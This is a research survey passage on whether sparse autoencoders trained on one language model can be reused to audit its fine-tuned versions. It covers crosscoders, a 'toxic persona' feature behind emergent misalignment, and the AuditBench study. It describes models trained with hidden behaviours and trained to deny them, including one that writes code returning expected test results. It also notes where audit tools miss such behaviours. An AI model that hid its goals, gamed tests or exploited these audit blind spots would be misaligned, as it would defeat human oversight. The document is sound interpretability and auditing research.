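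To find which features fine-tuning had changed, Chopra moved the source model's activations along the main directions in which fine-tuning had shifted them and counted the features that switched on or off. A language model then sorted the most affected features into categories by their published descriptions. At layer 22, features for computer code were the largest category for both GSM8K (5 of 20 features) and MultiNLI (4 of 10), although neither task involves programming. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that the training task does not reliably predict which labels need rechecking.

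Chopra also concludes that safety training acts mainly on early layers, because WildJailbreak had 30 affected features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. These counts are weak evidence. The method kept ten features for every direction it flagged as unusual, so the counts only show that it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. WildJailbreak's feature cosine also fell much further at layer 22 than at layer 7.

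### Reconciling the figures with Mistral's 0.958

Kutsyk and colleagues found a mean feature activation similarity of 0.958 for Mistral, much higher than Chopra's 0.557, but the two numbers measure different kinds of similarity. Each model's feature activations can be laid out in a table with one row for each token and one column for each feature. Kutsyk and colleagues compared the models' columns to see whether a feature follows the same pattern across tokens, while Chopra compared the rows to see whether a token has the same mixture of features.

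Features can correlate perfectly with their values from before fine-tuning even when the cosine similarity for a token is below 1. Suppose two features each have a strength of 10 on a token, and fine-tuning leaves the first unchanged but cuts the second to a fifth of its strength on every token. Both features still have a correlation of 1, because correlation ignores scale, but the cosine for that token is (10 × 10 + 10 × 2) / (√200 × √104), or about 0.83. Kutsyk and colleagues also left out features active on more than a tenth of tokens, while Chopra's cosine includes them on every token where they are active.

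Depth probably explains much of the remaining difference. The Mistral SAE is at layer 8 of 32, about a quarter of the way through the model. Chopra's layer 7 of 26 is at a similar depth, and its feature cosines were between 0.87 and 0.95. The 0.557 comes from a layer about 85% of the way through. The texts also differ: Kutsyk and colleagues used the SAE's own training data, while Chopra used examples of the task the model had just been trained on.

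Both comparisons use the same recorded strengths, so making both takes little extra work. The column comparison helps in judging whether a feature's old label still fits. The row comparison is more useful for explaining a single response by listing the features active in it.

### Conditions for reuse

**The fine-tuned model should descend directly from the source model.** Sharing an architecture and training data is not enough. McCann (2026) found in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that independently trained transformers can compute the same function while their residual streams differ by essentially a random rotation. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a forum post on this finding, describes tests on a toy model and nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, trained from different random starts. Comparing the SAEs' feature directions suggested that the models had learned the same features,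 but applying one model's SAE to another's activations gave a negative reconstruction score, as it did for Gemma.

McCann uses a single batch of text to find the rotation that brings one model's activations closest to the other's, and the SAE then works without retraining. The same step would be worth trying on Gemma v1. If one rotation restored the reconstruction, the chat model would have kept much of the base model's structure in different coordinates. The method has not been tested on models above 10 billion parameters.

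It also matters how many rounds of fine-tuning separate the audited model from the one the SAE was trained on. The Gemma Python model was fine-tuned from the chat model, so an SAE trained on the chat model would have been one round away instead of two. Where SAEs exist for both the base and chat models, as they do for some recent families, the one for the nearest ancestor is the better first choice.

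**The test should use the layer that the audit will use.** A good result at one layer doesn't guarantee a good result at another. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compared SAEs trained on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. On the instruction-tuned model, the two SAEs had nearly identical effects at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, but their effects on the model's prediction error diverged at layer 27, the deepest tested. Galichin and colleagues stopped at about 75% of each model's depth, so their favourable results don't cover the last layers, where an auditor might look for what a model is about to write.

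**The test should use the kind of text that the audit will use.** Most of the loss in Galichin and colleagues' experiments came from the change of text. The Qwen models were an exception, which the team attributes to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data. Developers rarely publish pretraining data in full, so an auditor usually can't tell in advance whether a base model is another exception. The same caution applies to the activation cosine. Mistral's average of 0.965 comes from general pretraining text, and Kutsyk and colleagues did not measure the cosine on the mathematics problems MetaMath was made for.

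## What a reused SAE can and cannot show in an audit

The most ambitious use of a transferred SAE discussed in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* is repeating a base model's safety analysis on the fine-tuned model, which Kutsyk and colleagues did not attempt. To carry over a conclusion about deception, for example, an auditor would have to show that the SAE's features keep their meanings and connections after fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning added no deceptive property missing from its dictionary.

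The second requirement is harder to meet because an SAE can represent activations only with its own directions. Even the Mistral SAE left part of MetaMath's activations unexplained, and that part could contain a new property. A reused SAE is therefore better at showing that a property is present than that it is absent.

### Lost and new features

A reader of the post suggested using dead features, which never activate, to find out what fine-tuning removes or adds. A base-model feature that is dead in the fine-tuned model might mark something the model can no longer recognise. Features from an SAE trained on a chat model that are dead in the base model might mark something that chat training taught.

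Kutsyk replied that one SAE is not enough to answer either question. If a feature stops activating after fine-tuning, the model may have lost the property it represented, or may now represent that property along a direction that the encoder misses. The same ambiguity arises when a chat model's feature does not activate in the base model. Similar activation patterns are more informative, since they suggest that both models have the property.

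The reader then asked whether a small one-layer model could learn to predict a feature's activations from the residual stream. Kutsyk worried that the training labels would be noise if they came from an SAE that no longer fits the fine-tuned model. An auditor could avoid this by taking the labels from the source model, where the SAE works, and training the predictor on the fine-tuned model's activations for the same text. If the predictor succeeds on a feature that no longer activates in the fine-tuned model, that model's residual stream still contains the information. That wouldn't prove the model uses it, and the method can't find new features.

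Kutsyk proposed training separate SAEs on the base and fine-tuned models and matching their features by how similarly they activate on the same text. A fine-tuned model's feature with no match would be new, provided the base model's SAE had found all of the base model's features. Kutsyk called this "a pretty strong assumption".

A later experiment casts doubt on the assumption. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

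SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs trained on a smaller model, Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

Many unmatched features had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given that description, a language model could distinguish texts that activated the feature from texts that didn't about 87% of the time. The closest feature in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words. An auditor who found the citation feature only in a fine-tuned model's SAE might conclude that the model had been trained on legal documents, even though a different random seed could explain why the feature appeared in only one SAE.

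Kutsyk's method needs a baseline for how many features go unmatched without fine-tuning. An auditor can get one by training two SAEs on the source model with different seeds and counting the unmatched features. If 70% are unmatched between those two SAEs and 75% are unmatched between the source and fine-tuned models, fine-tuning may account for only a small part of the difference. This comparison requires training three SAEs, and reuse was attractive because it avoided extra training.

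Paulo and Belrose matched features by direction. Matching them by activation pattern, as Kutsyk suggested, might find more pairs. Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs of the kind Kutsyk and colleagues describe, trained with the older sparsity penalty, agree more across seeds than newer TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active per token. But the features without a match were the ones that activated least often, which is a problem for an audit because a behaviour with a rare trigger may depend on such features.

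Starting the second SAE from the first one's weights, as Kissane and colleagues did in their Mistral repair, takes less compute and gives each feature an obvious counterpart. But a feature may stay near its old direction only because training started there.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder removes the need for matching by learning one dictionary for both models. It takes the two models' activations on a token and computes a single strength fⱼ for each feature, but every feature has two directions:

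x_base ≈ b_base + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,base

x_chat ≈ b_chat + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,chat

If fine-tuning moved a property, the feature's base and chat directions differ. If only the chat model has the property, the base direction should shrink to zero. In principle, this distinguishes the two cases, which Kutsyk could not do with one SAE.

In practice, early crosscoders made many shared properties look new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, by Minder, Dumas and colleagues, traces this to the training penalty, which for each feature is

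fⱼ (‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,chat‖)

One problem, complete shrinkage, is that the penalty can push the base direction to zero when a property is present in the base model but weaker there. The other problem, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder splits a shared property into separate features. Suppose a property has strength f and a direction of length 1 in each model. The penalty for one shared feature is f(1 + 1) = 2f. The total penalty for a base-only feature and a chat-only feature is f(1 + 0) + f(0 + 1) = 2f, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature.

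Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder of this kind on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Of its features, 3,176 appeared to be chat-only, but most of these failed a test of whether they were absent from the base model. The team then trained another crosscoder with BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text. Splitting a property between two features now takes two of these limited activations, and most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed the test. They included features for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

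BatchTopK is closely related to the TopK method that Paulo and Belrose found more dependent on the seed, so an auditor who trains a crosscoder would be wise to train a second one and give more weight to chat-only features that appear in both. Each fine-tuned model needs its own crosscoder, which makes the method better suited to examining one model closely than to searching through hundreds.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

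The best evidence that a reused SAE can help an audit comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied why fine-tuning on narrowly bad data can make a model behave badly in general. For example, after GPT-4o was trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

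The team trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, expecting that the important representations form during pretraining. They then applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning on good or bad advice. The search for the responsible features had three stages:

1. They ran 44 test prompts through the models and ranked features by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning on bad data. They kept 1,000 candidates.
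2. They steered the models by adding or subtracting multiples of each candidate's direction dᵢ. Ten features stood out because adding them made the original chat model misbehave and subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better.
3. They read the texts that activated these ten features most strongly.

The feature with the largest effect, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Its change in activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their comparison. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm or satire.

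Using one dictionary for both models simplified the first stage, because the team could subtract one set of activations from the other without matching features. The team then used steering to test each feature's effect in the fine-tuned model, which Kutsyk and colleagues' logit similarity could not do.

The SAE also gave an early warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good training data, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at 5% bad data, while the tests still measured 0% misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

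The team acknowledged that this was a fairly easy audit. They already knew the bad behaviour, had prompts that produced it and could grade it automatically. The fine-tuning was also brief, so they expected the models' representations to stay similar enough for an ordinary SAE to work. They suggested that longer training might require crosscoders. To partly check whether the method depended on knowing the behaviour in advance, they repeated the ranking on the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, a list short enough for a person to read.

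Two members of the team described further limits in a follow-up. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the features whose activations change most need not cause the behaviour, so the first stage can discard the ones that matter. The method also needs two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves. Their alternative uses a single model and estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular answer:

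δᵢ = −(g · dᵢ) ((a − ā) · dᵢ)

Here a is the activation on a token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the model's loss on the answer, which measures how small changes to a would affect that loss. The score is high when moving along dᵢ would make the answer more likely and the activation already lies unusually far in that direction. The final score is the average of this score over the prompt's tokens, minus the score for an acceptable answer to the same prompt.

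A test on a model trained to give inaccurate health information used 35 pairs of good and bad answers. The top 100 features ranked by this score included more that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 ranked by change in activation. A second test, on a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately, gave the same result.

The formula uses the decoder directions and bypasses the encoder. This should help with a reused SAE, because a feature can score highly even if the encoder no longer detects it properly. But if fine-tuning has moved the property away from dᵢ, the score may still miss it. The auditor also needs examples of the bad behaviour, so the method is better suited to explaining known problems than to finding unknown ones.

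### Old features in new roles

A feature can matter to a fine-tuned model for reasons that its old label doesn't suggest. In their work on feature drift, Galichin and colleagues looked for features involved in refusing harmful requests in Gemma 2 2B. They applied a base-model SAE to both the base and chat models. For each model, they ranked features by how much more active they were on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. Only 5 features were in the top 64 for both models.

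The team then used the combined directions of the top features to intervene on the chat model's activations. The combination chosen from the chat model's activations influenced whether the model refused, while the one chosen from the base model's activations had much less effect. The features that mattered were already in the base SAE's dictionary, but an auditor looking only at the base model's activations on harmful instructions would have missed most of them.

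Part of the difference between the two lists may come from reading the base model's activations at a newline instead of at the end of a conversation template. Running the base model on the chat template as well would show how much this mattered. The selected features also captured only part of the refusal direction the team had measured. The best combination of 64 had a cosine of 0.51 with that direction, so it accounted for about a quarter (0.51²) of the direction's squared length.

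An auditor who searches the old labels for words like "refusal" could miss these features. A safer method is to find the features that are active during the behaviour and relabel them using the fine-tuned model's activations. Some old labels will still be accurate. In Wang and colleagues' study, for example, the main sarcasm features responded to sarcastic writing in pretraining documents and to requests for a sarcastic assistant in chat data.

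### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether various tools help an auditor who, unlike the OpenAI team, doesn't know what to look for. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained half the models on example conversations and half on documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them not to admit it.

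The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained the SAE in this test on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, using a large collection of chat conversations. All 56 models were fine-tuned from that chat model. AuditBench therefore tests reusing an SAE from a chat model on fine-tuned versions of it, but not the larger step from a base model to a chat model.

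The SAE provided little benefit on any type of model. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tools were black-box, meaning they need no access to the model's activations. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts for the target and gave the agent the results. With three versions of this method, the agent succeeded in between 51.6% and 58.0% of audits.

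The SAE did help in one case, with models trained on documents to be sceptical of AI regulation and then trained on examples of not confessing:

| Tool added to chat | Successful audits out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| SAE | 8 |
| Activation oracle (a language model that describes activations in words) | 14 |
| Prefilling (forcing the start of the target's answer), with generated prompts | 15 |
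| Text completion (continuing text outside the chat format), with generated prompts | 15 |

The SAE showed features for AI governance and regulation, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy, but three other tools did better on the same model.

The design of the SAE tool may explain part of its poor overall result, so AuditBench is better evidence against this tool than against reuse in general. The tool listed the strongest features on 50 fixed prompts, after filtering out those that seemed syntactic or incoherent. The agent could not run the SAE on text of its own choosing, so a behaviour with an unusual trigger might never have shown up. The tool also ranked features by their strength in the target model alone, and many of them would probably be just as strong in the original Llama model. Subtracting the original model's activations, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-4o, would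 have removed these features, and a reused SAE makes this easy.

Useful features did not always lead the agent to the right answer. One hidden behaviour was to write code that merely returned the expected test results when a problem was impossible. The SAE revealed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may make better use of such evidence.

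A public SAE may also lack the features an auditor most wants. Goodfire removed about 3.5% of the features from its SAE for Llama 3.3 70B before releasing it, and about 30% from the one for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures include dead features, but Goodfire also deliberately removed harmful ones, and a feature like OpenAI's toxic persona might well have been among them. Goodfire offers safety researchers access to the removed features on request, so an auditor should ask for them before treating a lack of findings from the public SAE as reassuring.

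### The post's influence

Kutsyk and colleagues' post drew eight comments, half of them replies from the authors. After the first commenter noticed that the code was private, the authors made it public. Their correction about logit similarity also cites a comment for the point that a feature may survive but change direction.

At least one later paper cites the post, by Chen and colleagues on fine-tuning a language model around its SAE. Galichin and colleagues instead credit Kissane and colleagues with showing that SAEs transfer to chat models, and AuditBench cites neither study. Kissane and colleagues released their trained SAEs along with *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*.
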